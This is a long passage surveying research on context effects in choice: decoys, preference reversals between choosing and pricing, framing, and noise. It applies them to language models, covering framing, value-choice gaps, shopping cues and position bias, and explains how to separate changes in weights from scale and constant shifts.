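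The two models make opposite predictions about the effect of adding the decoy, draft E. With only A and B, honesty and kindness both have a range of 2, so the drafts tie. Adding E leaves honesty's range at 2 and increases kindness's to 3. In the relative thinking model, each weight is one divided by the range, so A scores 3/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 and B scores 1/2 + 3/3 = 1.50. In the focusing model, each weight is proportional to the range, so A scores 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 and B scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights on honesty and kindness are (0.6, 0.4) under relative thinking, the same as in the consultation, and (0.4, 0.6) under focusing, the same as in the condolence message.

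Salience theory, by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, gives extra weight to whichever of an option's attributes stands out most from its average across the menu. In one common version, an attribute with score x and average m has a salience of |x − m| / (x + m). Kindness is the more salient attribute for A, with a salience of 0.14 compared with 0.13 for honesty. For B, honesty is more salient, at 0.40 compared with 0.38 for kindness. Each draft's weaker attribute therefore gets the extra weight. If that weight is 0.6, both drafts score 1.8, the same as without E.

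Divisive normalisation comes from neuroscience, where a neuron's response often depends on its input divided by the activity around it. One method divides each option's score on an attribute by that attribute's total across the menu. Another compares options in pairs, divides an option's score by the sum of both scores and a constant, and then adds up the results. Both methods give each attribute its own divisor, so they can change the ratio of the weights, unlike the single divisor at the last step of a transformer.

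| Rule | Score of A with E on the menu | Score of B with E on the menu | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative thinking (one over the range) | 1.83 | 1.50 | A |
| Focusing (proportional to the range) | 9 | 11 | B |
| Salience | 1.80 | 1.80 | Neither |
| Association (proportional to the total) | 2.27 | 1.73 | A |
| Normalisation by the total | 0.68 | 0.89 | B |
| Pairwise normalisation, constant of 0 | 2.50 | 2.25 | A |
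| Pairwise normalisation, constant of 1 | 1.73 | 1.75 | B |

A and B tie under every rule when E is absent, so the differences in the table come entirely from the decoy. The claim that the decoy shifts attention therefore yields a prediction only once we specify the rule and, for pairwise normalisation, the size of the constant.

### Which rule fits people?

Huber and colleagues used four kinds of decoy, so their results can help compare the rules. They put each attribute on a five-level scale. The target, the option the decoy should help, scores 5 on its stronger attribute and 3 on its weaker one. Its competitor has the reverse scores. The last two columns below show the weight each rule gives the target's stronger attribute. Without a decoy, this weight would be 0.50.

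| Decoy's scores (target's stronger attribute, weaker attribute) | Average gain in target's share | Relative thinking | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 13 points | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| (5, 1) | 13 points | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| (4, 2) | 8 points | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| (4, 3) | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Focusing would put the weight below 0.50 for the first three decoys, so it predicts the wrong direction. Association comes closest to the order of the results, but both it and relative thinking predict that the (5, 1) decoy would work better than the (5, 2) decoy, and it didn't. Huber and colleagues concluded from this that a wider range couldn't be the whole explanation. Neither the gain from the (4, 3) decoy nor the difference between the gains of 13 and 8 points was statistically significant, so this evidence can't decide between association and relative thinking.

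In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory experiment designed to separate focusing from relative thinking. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. He estimated that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

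But range can't be all that matters. Daviet and Webb (2019), in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, added another decoy that scored within the existing ranges. A rule based only on ranges predicts no change in the odds between the original options, but the target's share relative to its competitor fell significantly. The response also varied a lot between people.

Focusing may still describe some choices. In experiments with real-effort tasks, a wide range of values on an attribute reduced its influence when the choices were simple, but increased it when the choices had more attributes or people were under time pressure. If this holds up, the same person could show relative thinking in a simple choice, such as between two beers, and focusing in a more complex one, such as between two flats.

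People may also learn from the menu. *Relative Thinking* (2016), an economist's blog post, suggests that many comparison effects are unconscious inferences about what the options are worth, like the diner's inference from the frog's legs. A shopper who doesn't know what a good toaster costs can learn something from seeing an expensive one. If so, the comparison changes the shopper's belief about the toaster rather than the weight on price. The largest dispute in this literature has been about the quality of the evidence, which the post rates as very low for nearly all of these effects.

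### Does the attraction effect survive outside the laboratory?

In most demonstrations of the attraction effect, participants see two or three products, each described by two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, point out that people shopping for a television look at the screens in the shop rather than choosing between a picture quality of 7.3 for $390 and one of 8.8 for $610. Frederick and colleagues knew of only five studies that had found the effect with less stylised options. In their own experiments, the effect typically disappeared when people tasted a drink or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room.

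Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts gave a reliable effect, fewer than they would have expected from the statistical power of their studies. The effect was substantially smaller when they described the options in meaningful words or showed pictures.

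Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that a decoy has little effect on people who already have a clear preference (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul 2016), as we should expect if the decoy works by changing the weights. Under relative thinking, draft E moves the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5 points of kindness per point of honesty. A shift of that size would hardly affect a doctor who already wants 4 points of kindness for each point of honesty given up. But the reply also limits the effect's importance, since the decoy mainly affects people who are close to indifferent. Crosetto and Gaudeul criticise earlier research for studying only such cases.

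The attraction effect doesn't depend on describing options with numerals. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) notes that animals, which can't read quality ratings, also show it. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), researchers at Aviz, a French visualisation group, presented options as points on scatterplots. Two of their three experiments gave good evidence for the effect, and the other was inconclusive.

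One explanation is that people have to notice that the decoy is worse. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes four experiments with visual stimuli, where some earlier studies had found the opposite effect. The attraction effect appeared when the decoy was clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. People can easily see this when they compare numbers, but may not when they compare photographs of hotel rooms. This would explain many of the failures to find the effect without making it an artefact, but it would also mean that the conditions for it are often missing in ordinary shopping.

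Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attraction effect. Castillo points out that researchers use the name for two different results, only one of which violates regularity. Suppose half of a group of doctors choose draft A and half choose draft B. After someone adds draft E, 48% choose A, 42% choose B and 10% choose E. Among the doctors who choose A or B, the share choosing A has risen from 50% to 53%, which violates Luce's condition. But fewer doctors choose A than before, so regularity holds.

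*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that the attraction, similarity and compromise effects were all robust when measured by relative shares, but that the attraction and compromise effects were weak when measured by absolute shares. There is therefore good evidence that menus change the odds between options, but much weaker evidence that a decoy makes more people choose the target.

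The largest field study used 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain's records. Devine and colleagues (2025) found that shoppers were more likely to choose a wine when a clearly inferior one (a decoy) was also on sale, but the shift was only about 1%, and it depended on the shoppers' past experience. The decoys weren't assigned at random, so shoppers who faced different selections may also have had different tastes. Even if the decoys caused the whole shift, it is far smaller than the 9 points that Huber and colleagues found among students choosing from short lists of numbers.

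## When does a change of wording or of task reverse a preference?

A preference can also reverse without a decoy, when the menu stays the same and only the wording or the task changes. In the additive model, this happens only if the change moves the ratio of the weights past the rate at which the two options trade one value for the other. For drafts A and B, that rate is one to one. If the drafts, the reader or the system's information also changes, a fixed utility function might explain the reversal.

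### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

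The 173 students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they usually put a higher price on the long shot. 127 of them did so in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 51.0% | 11.6% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
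| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 53.2% | 38.8% | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 57.1% | 29.8% | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the last experiment, 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the price the student had named, the student sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Under this rule, students do best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to them.

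Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The amount to win therefore dominates prices, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

We can write this as a change of weights. Leaving out the small losses, let a bet's score be

w_p × log(chance of winning) + w_m × log(amount to win)

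The safer bet is three times as likely to win, but the long shot's prize is four times as large. The safer bet therefore scores higher when w_p/w_m is above log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26. A person whose ratio is 1.5 when choosing and 1 when pricing will choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, gives more direct evidence that the weights differ between choosing and pricing. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safer bet, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible loss had no such effect on prices. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, more students priced the long shot higher (0.55), but the relative size of the prizes made no difference to their choices (−0.03).

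Grether and Plott brought the effect to economists' attention in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). Collins and James (2015) note that it persisted despite the changes Grether and Plott made to the method. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) recount in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* that it also appeared among experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. They say it violates "procedure invariance", the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking.

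### The more important attribute

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that the ratio of the weights depends on the task. In one of their problems, people compared two programmes to reduce traffic deaths in Israel. The first would cost $55 million and reduce deaths to 500 a year, while the second would cost $12 million and reduce them to 570. The first programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life.

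When people chose between the two programmes, 67% took the first, which implied an exchange rate of at least $614,000 per life. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally good. Only 4% of them gave an amount that implied a rate that high.

The proposed reason is that people often choose the option that is better on the more important attribute, here human lives, whereas filling in a number forces them to weigh one attribute against the other. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the result to other tasks. Participants favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or priced them. Ratings fell in between.

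Pricing bets may involve a further effect. An attribute tends to count for more when it is in the same units as the answer, and the prize and the price are both amounts of money. A hospital could see either effect if it asked the writing system to pick a draft one day and to score each draft out of ten for kindness and overall quality the next.

### What is easy to judge

In experiments that Christopher Hsee published in 1996, students said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was the new-looking one and $20 if it was the torn one. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one.

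Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can judge a torn cover. People therefore give the number of entries little weight when they see one dictionary, and more weight when they see both and can compare the numbers.

However, a student who sees both dictionaries also learns from the second that 10,000 entries isn't many, much as Luce and Raiffa's diner learned something about the cook from seeing frog's legs on the menu. A student with fixed tastes could therefore give the same answers. An experimenter could test this by telling students who see only one dictionary how many entries such books usually have. If the reversal disappeared, missing information would explain it just as well as a shift in weights does.

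### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect probably doesn't come from context-dependent weights. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

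The usual explanation is that the wording moves the reference point, the outcome that counts as zero. If the starting point is that everyone dies, survivors are gains. If it is that everyone lives, deaths are losses. People also become less sensitive as either kind of number grows. Suppose the value of saving n people is √n and the value of losing n people is −√n. Then

- saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1, and the gamble is worth √600 / 3 = 8.2;
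- losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and the gamble is worth −2√600 / 3 = −16.3.

The agent prefers the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, even though the curve and probabilities are the same. In the additive model, the wording changes the scores but not the weights. The reversal still rules out a fixed utility function over the number of deaths, since that number is the same in both versions.

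This assumes that people read the two versions as equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. Readers who interpret it that way are choosing between different options in the two versions.

### Could it be noise?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so some reversals will appear even if their preferences never change. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this noise can also produce reversals in a consistent direction if choices and valuations are not equally noisy.

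Suppose someone values a gamble at $11 and can take $10 for certain instead. The price they put on the gamble varies around $11 with a standard deviation of $1, so it falls below $10 about 16% of the time. When they choose between the two, the value they act on varies around $11 with a standard deviation of $4, so they take the certain $10 about 40% of the time. They look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although the gamble is worth $11 to them in both tasks.

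If the noise is symmetric, it can't push one person's two percentages to opposite sides of 50%. The same limit applies to a group if people's preferences are also spread symmetrically and don't depend on how noisy their answers are. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked 323 earlier experiments against this limit. The group's results fell outside it in 45% of the experiments, but in only 20% by more than chance sampling could explain. In 424 newer experiments, the figures were 23% and 12%.

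Lichtenstein and Slovic's averages are also close to the limit. In their first experiment, 51.0% of choices and 11.6% of prices favoured the safer bet, so the results exceed the limit by one percentage point. The evidence from the 49 pairs is harder to explain as noise. Noisier choices would weaken the effect of every attribute on choices. But the possible loss affected only choices and the size of the prize affected only prices, which a difference in weights explains.

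O'Donoghue and colleagues also ran a more powerful test on the newer experiments, which had recorded choices and valuations from the same people. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of experiments. When the options were a sure amount and a lottery, people were generally more cautious in choosing if the lottery had two outcomes, but more cautious in valuing if it had three. When both options were lotteries, neither task consistently made people more cautious. The rejections could partly reflect the normality assumption being wrong. But if they are correct, preferences depend on the task, and the traditional claim that choosing makes people more cautious is too simple.

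### Eighty-two models and one vote

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 language models two versions of a question about a vote. In the first, anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies if fewer than half of all people pick B. In the second, anyone who picks B dies if more than half pick A, and everyone survives if more than half pick B. Each model answered each version 20 times.

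The models picked B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The share rose from 0% to 100% for the three Mistral models. For the three DeepSeek models, it rose from 25% to 35%, which was not statistically significant.

Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent, but readers of the second have to infer that people who pick A survive if A wins, which is explicit in the first. The experiment used only this one pair of prompts, so we can't tell which difference in wording mattered.

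A model's answer should also depend on how it expects others to vote. Picking B is safe if most people pick B, and the second wording makes B look like what a cooperative group would choose. A model with fixed weights on its own survival and on everyone else's could switch to B because it expects more of the others to pick B. An experimenter could check this by stating in both versions that, for example, 45% of the others have already committed to B. If the gap between the versions remained, a change in expectations would be a much weaker explanation.

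We also can't infer from the size of the gap how far the logits moved. Wang and Zhang sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.1, which divides every logit by 0.1 before the softmax. A model whose logit for B is 0.2 higher than for A would pick B 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 88% of the time at 0.1. A small shift in a model that was close to indifferent can therefore look like a complete reversal.

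Reasoning seems to reduce the effect. The share picking B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% when models answered without visible thinking, but only from 0.3% to 25.4% with thinking turned on. Similarly, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) treats framing effects in people as part of a study of intuitions, the preferences that people form quickly and with little reflection. But Wang and Zhang call their analysis of thinking exploratory, and the two groups of answers came partly from different models, so the thinking may not have caused the difference.

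### Rating outcomes alone and together

Language models also show a version of the difference between separate and joint evaluation. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They don't take the answers as evidence that models feel anything. They fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. A power of 1 gives a straight line, and a lower power means each extra pound adds less to the strength of the rating than the one before.

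When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the powers ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. When two of these models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the amounts in one prompt, the powers rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The powers fell between these ranges when a model could see its own earlier ratings.

An agent must choose between £4 for certain and an even chance of winning £10 or nothing. If it chose by its separate ratings, with a power of 0.2, the gamble would be worth 0.5 × 10^0.2 = 0.79 and the £4 would be worth 4^0.2 = 1.32, so it would take the £4. If it chose by its joint ratings, with a power of 1, the gamble would be worth 5 and the £4 would be worth 4, so it would take the gamble.

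As in the disease problem, this difference comes from the shape of the scores. But the relative weight of gains and losses also changed. In separate prompts, eight of the nine models gave gains a larger scale than equal losses. In joint evaluation, the gap in scale disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5.

Neither set of ratings reliably predicts what the models choose. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher average payoff, even when each choice was in its own prompt. For GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, a formula built from the model's own ratings didn't reliably predict its choices better than one built from the money alone. A developer who treated a model's one-by-one ratings of outcomes as its utility function could badly mispredict its decisions.

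### Stated values and choices

A similar problem arises when researchers compare the values a model endorses with the values reflected in its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a general principle, then about particular cases. On average, the probability that GPT-4.1 would follow a principle differed by 0.37 between the general question and the cases. But some cases changed the options. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one case involved a car that would kill two people to save five. A model can answer yes to the first and no to the second without any change in its values.

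Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, varied the permitted answers instead. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. For each model, they ranked the values by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

When models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models. It generally rose when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

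Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains much of the pattern. If a model's weights on two values are nearly equal, a slight change of wording could reverse its forced choice between them. Leaving such pairs out of the stated ranking removes much of that noise. But many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, which left too few decisive choices for a stable ranking. A correlation near zero in that condition is therefore weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

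Telling a model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas also didn't reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking. For many models, including all the Claude models in the study, the choices matched the ranking less well. Either the stated ranking doesn't describe what drives the choices, or the models don't apply such a ranking well to particular cases.

### Does any frame show the true preference?

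Psychologists who study preference reversals often conclude that people have no stable preference beforehand and construct one when asked. Some economists answer that people do have stable preferences and that direct choices measure them best. The traffic problem counts against treating choices as the standard, because people may have used a rule of thumb to choose the first programme, without considering what saving each extra life would cost.

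The economist Douglas Bernheim's view is close to the additive model. He suggests that people have many separate reactions to an option, and combine them into an overall judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question. The weights they use may depend on the context. If so, there is no stored total that a frame could reveal or distort. Bernheim leaves open where the weights come from, and shard theory could be read as a hypothesis about that.

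Bernheim still thinks that choices can show what is better for someone. He looks for the contexts in which people understand their options and draws conclusions only from their choices there. In a version he developed with Antonio Rangel, one option counts as better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available.

We can apply a similar rule to the drafts, using the system's rankings because a softmax policy picks each option some of the time. Suppose two wordings of the physician's request give the system weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Draft C, the gentle but clear one, scores higher than draft A under both wordings, 2.24 to 2.2 under the first and 2.16 to 1.8 under the second. Draft B comes last under the first wording and first under the second. The rule therefore ranks C above A and leaves B unranked.

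The result depends heavily on which wordings count. Under a third wording with weights (0.7, 0.3), A would beat C by 2.4 to 2.28, and the rule would no longer rank any draft above another. To keep C above A, someone would have to show that the system misunderstood its options under the third wording. That may be possible if the wording was confusing, but understanding the options doesn't always remove the conflict. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that many people who reread both versions of the disease problem still wanted the sure option in one and the gamble in the other, and also wanted their two answers to agree.

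## How can one tell a change of weights from noise or a constant added to one option?

If a system picks draft A more often in one context than in another, A's lead in the logits has grown, but the weights may be the same. To find out what changed, an experimenter has to offer several pairs of drafts in each context.

### Three ways to favour draft A

Suppose two drafts differ only in honesty and kindness. The first draft's lead over the second in context c is then

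lead(c) = k(c) + s_H(c) × (difference in honesty) + s_K(c) × (difference in kindness)

The constant k(c) is the amount the context adds to the first draft regardless of its scores. The slopes s_H(c) and s_K(c) are the amounts that one point of honesty and one point of kindness, respectively, add to the logit. In the additive model, the slopes are the weights and the constant is zero.

A context can multiply both slopes by the same factor, which makes choices more or less noisy. It can change only the constant added to one option. Or it can reweight the values by changing the ratio of the slopes.

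In the consultation, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.4, and A leads B by 0.4. The lead rises to 0.8 if both slopes double, if the system gains a bias of 0.4 towards the draft listed first (here A), or if the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3. All three raise the chance of A from 60% to 69%. Other pairs tell them apart, as these chances of picking the first draft show:

| First draft compared with the second | Consultation | Slopes doubled | Constant of 0.4 | Weights of (0.7, 0.3) |
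|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points more honest, 2 less kind (A against B) | 60% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Same scores | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 point more honest, 2 less kind | 45% | 40% | 55% | 52% |

Comparing two drafts with the same scores isolates the constant. In the last row, doubling the slopes moves the chance further below 50%, while the new weights move it above 50%. Three pairs like these are enough to work out the constant and both slopes, and more pairs can be used to test whether the equation fits.

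The slopes have to be in logits, because percentages can mislead. Adding 0.4 to a lead of 0 raises the chance from 50% to 60%, but adding it to a lead of 2 raises the chance only from 88% to 92%. A constant that favours one draft can therefore make a system look less sensitive to honesty even though its slope in logits hasn't changed.

The experimenter should also use the same pairs in both contexts. Louviere et al. point out that differences in the options people see can produce apparent differences in constants, sensitivity to attributes and the variability of choice.

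### Why scale and weight are confounded

In the random-utility account of softmax, doubling all the weights has the same effect on the choice probabilities as halving the spread of the random amounts added to the scores. The probabilities depend only on α × β, where β is a weight and α is the scale, which falls as the spread rises. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, stress that setting α to 1, as economists usually do, doesn't separate the scale from the weights.

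Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed in 1993 how to allow for differences in noise when comparing two sets of choices. The analyst checks whether multiplying all the slopes in one set by the same number gives the slopes in the other. Slopes of (0.6, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.8) pass this test, so noise alone could explain the difference, but slopes of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3) fail it.

The test also works when the scale and the weights change together. Suppose the slopes for honesty and kindness go from (0.6, 0.4) to (1.4, 0.6). We can't tell how much of the increase comes from the change of scale, but the exchange rate has risen from 1.5 to 2.33 points of kindness per point of honesty, which a change of scale alone can't cause.

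A change of scale multiplies the constant as well as the slopes. So if the slopes double while a bias of 0.4 towards the first draft stays the same, a change in noise alone can't explain it. Hess and Rose similarly note that, in models where scale varies from person to person, holding the constants fixed amounts to assuming that everyone has the same scale.

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation between people is scale, meaning that all of a person's weights are higher or lower together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) examined the claim that much of the apparent variation in people's weights is really scale. It presented a model that allows for differences in both scale and individual weights, and compared it with simpler models on 10 datasets. Hess and Rose reply that when such a model fits better, the reason may only be that it allows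 more flexible distributions of the slopes.

Reading the logits directly doesn't remove the confound. Buchanan and Foster, who measured language models' choices between portfolios, assume that a unit of utility adds the same amount to the logit in every prompt. If a new prompt doubled every gap between logits, they would infer stronger preferences, even though unchanged preferences would fit equally well if each unit of utility now added twice as much to the logit.

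### A treat or a routine purchase

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) measured slopes and level shifts in language models to test a theory of human choice. The theory is by Bordalo, Shleifer and others, the economists who developed salience theory. It holds that a shopper first categorizes a purchase by recalling similar ones, and the category then sets the weights. Jam feels like a treat in a farm shop, so quality counts for more and price for less than in a convenience store, where jam feels like a staple.

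Sun and colleagues used five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked 12 models to choose between neighbouring versions, showing the two versions in both orders. Each question included either no cue or one of ten cues, which were grouped into five pairs. In one pair, a shopper looking for a chef's knife had either just finished a demanding project and felt that a treat was reasonable, or was making an ordinary purchase. In other pairs, the shopper paid with a gift card or from a bank account, or browsed a page with staff picks or one sorted by price.

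This gave 8,800 questions. Another 88,000 varied the price of the premium version up to double, and 44,000 varied the quality of its description, for a total of about 140,000.

Every model chose the premium version more often with treat cues than with routine cues, on average more than twice as often. The pair of cues about having earned a treat had the largest effect, a 248% increase, and the pair about gift cards had the smallest, a 36% increase. Without a cue, the models' choices were much closer to those with treat cues, so most of the difference came from routine cues making the models choose the premium version less often.

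To see whether the weights had changed, Sun and colleagues fitted an equation to the logits of the ten models that supplied them. Leaving out the controls for product and order, it is

lead of the premium version = k + k_T × T + (s + s_T × T) × log r

T is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine cue. In one set of fits, r is the factor by which the premium price rises. In the other, it is the ratio of the two versions' quality scores. The theory predicts a positive s_T in both, because treat cues should weaken the negative effect of price and strengthen the positive effect of quality.

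| Change from routine to treat cues | Share of model-cue combinations |
|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality (as predicted) | 26% |
| More sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% |
| More sensitive to both, or less sensitive to both | 62% |

If each sensitivity had moved up or down at random, these shares would have been about 25%, 25% and 50%, so the predicted pattern was about as common as expected by chance. The shifts also varied a lot. For example, a cue to focus on the experience of using the product made Gemma 3 27B less sensitive to both attributes and Qwen 3 8B more sensitive to both. No model showed the predicted pattern for all five pairs of cues.

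Under both kinds of cue, all ten models were less likely to choose the premium version as its price rose and more likely to choose it as its quality rose, so their choices weren't haphazard.

### Did the weights change?

The results count against the theory as an account of language models, but they don't show that the weights stayed the same. The ratio of the slopes also changed in the 12% of combinations that went the opposite way.

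The 62% may also include reweighting. If the slope for quality doubles while the slope for price becomes 10% steeper, a model becomes more sensitive to both, but it will also pay considerably more for quality. If both slopes double, only the scale changes. Sun and colleagues counted the directions of the changes and didn't test the ratio of the slopes, so the 26% is not the share of cases in which context changed the weights.

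The 12% of cases in which both slopes moved against the premium version are still a problem for the view that context works only by reweighting price and quality. Treat cues made models more likely to choose the premium version in almost every combination, so in most of these cases something other than the two slopes must have favoured it.

A fixed constant doesn't fit well either, because it would raise the premium version's lead by the same amount in every question. In the seven Gemma and Qwen models, cues had the most effect when the model was close to indifferent without one. They also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly practical, like dish soap, nor clearly for pleasure, like watercolour paints. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence for the first half of the theory, in which the chooser categorises the purchase. In a further test, the question had no cue but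 followed eight examples of other purchases. The premium share was 49% when all eight examples had routine cues and 74% when they all had treat cues.

The level shift k_T can reflect a change in the weight on price as well as a constant added to one option. In the price fits, the premium version still costs more than the standard one when r is 1, typically 2.2 times as much. If a cue reduces the weight on price, that original difference counts for less, and the change appears in k_T. Pairs of products with the same price and quality would be a cleaner test.

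Some of the cues also indicate what the shopper wants. One routine cue includes a request for a replacement "without overpaying". A model whose only aim is to satisfy the shopper should then choose the cheaper knife, so even a clear change in the slopes wouldn't show that the weights on the model's own values had changed. Sun and colleagues mention such inferences about the user as a possible explanation.

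The quality scores have a similar weakness. GPT 5.4 produced them, and people checked only 10%. The scores had a correlation of 0.96 with Claude's, but two language models may miss the same things. If a treat cue makes a model give more weight to how a knife feels in the hand, the model's slope on GPT's fixed score could change even though quality as a whole counts for as much as before. The comparison with people is also indirect, because it relies on earlier studies with different questions.

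With the cue about what to focus on, all four Qwen 3 models showed the predicted pattern when they reasoned before answering, but not otherwise. Results for the other cues remained inconsistent even with reasoning.

### A constant as one more value

A constant added to one option can always be redescribed as a change in the weight on some value. Suppose the premium version scores 1 on a value called "luxury" and the standard version scores 0. A treat cue that adds a constant to the premium version can then be described as raising the weight on luxury, but so far this only renames the constant.

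Describing a shift in choices as a change of weights becomes testable if the scores come from a source other than those choices. An experimenter could have people rate every product for luxury from 0 to 10 before looking at the models' choices. If the treat cue adds 0.1 to the logit per point of luxury, a product rated 8 should gain 0.3 relative to one rated 5 and 0.6 relative to one rated 2. This should also hold for products that the experimenter didn't use to estimate the 0.1. The cue should also help the more luxurious product when it is the cheaper of the two. A bias towards whichever product the prompt calls "premium", or lists first, would fail these tests.

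### Order, wording and temperature

A preference for a position in the list is the simplest kind of constant, and in some models it dominates. *PriceBench* (2026) tested language models as booking agents and found several that were locked to one position. If an experimenter shows such a model every pair in both orders, it picks the more expensive option exactly half the time, just like an indifferent model. Raising the temperature to 0.7 left four of the five models locked, and price still explained very little of the fifth one's choices.

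In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 pairs. They converted the slopes into willingness to pay by dividing the slope for each attribute by the size of the slope for price. This cancels any scale the two slopes share, as the figures for club access show. The slopes in the table are in standardised units.

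| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for club access | 1.94 | 3.72 | 9.94 |
| Slope for price | −1.17 | −3.12 | −13.25 |
| Willingness to pay for club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 |

Gemini's slope for club access is five times Llama's, but the price its choices imply for that access is less than half of Llama's. Human guests in an earlier study would pay HK$437.

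The constant for the second room was −1.98 in Llama and −1.93 after Reusens and colleagues swapped the rooms, so the bias came from the position, not the rooms. Swapping also changed some ratios, such as Llama's willingness to pay for a harbour view, which fell from HK$511 to HK$193. Paraphrasing the prompts had little effect on Gemini but a large effect on Llama, for which some estimates became negative. An experimenter who compares two contexts therefore has to show that the results differ more between the contexts than between paraphrases of the same context.

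A paraphrase also has to keep the facts the same. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved what the models would pay for it, but the short version left out the breakfast and evening cocktails. Reusens and colleagues see the drop as sensitivity to framing, though it may instead reflect a lower estimate of what the club offers.

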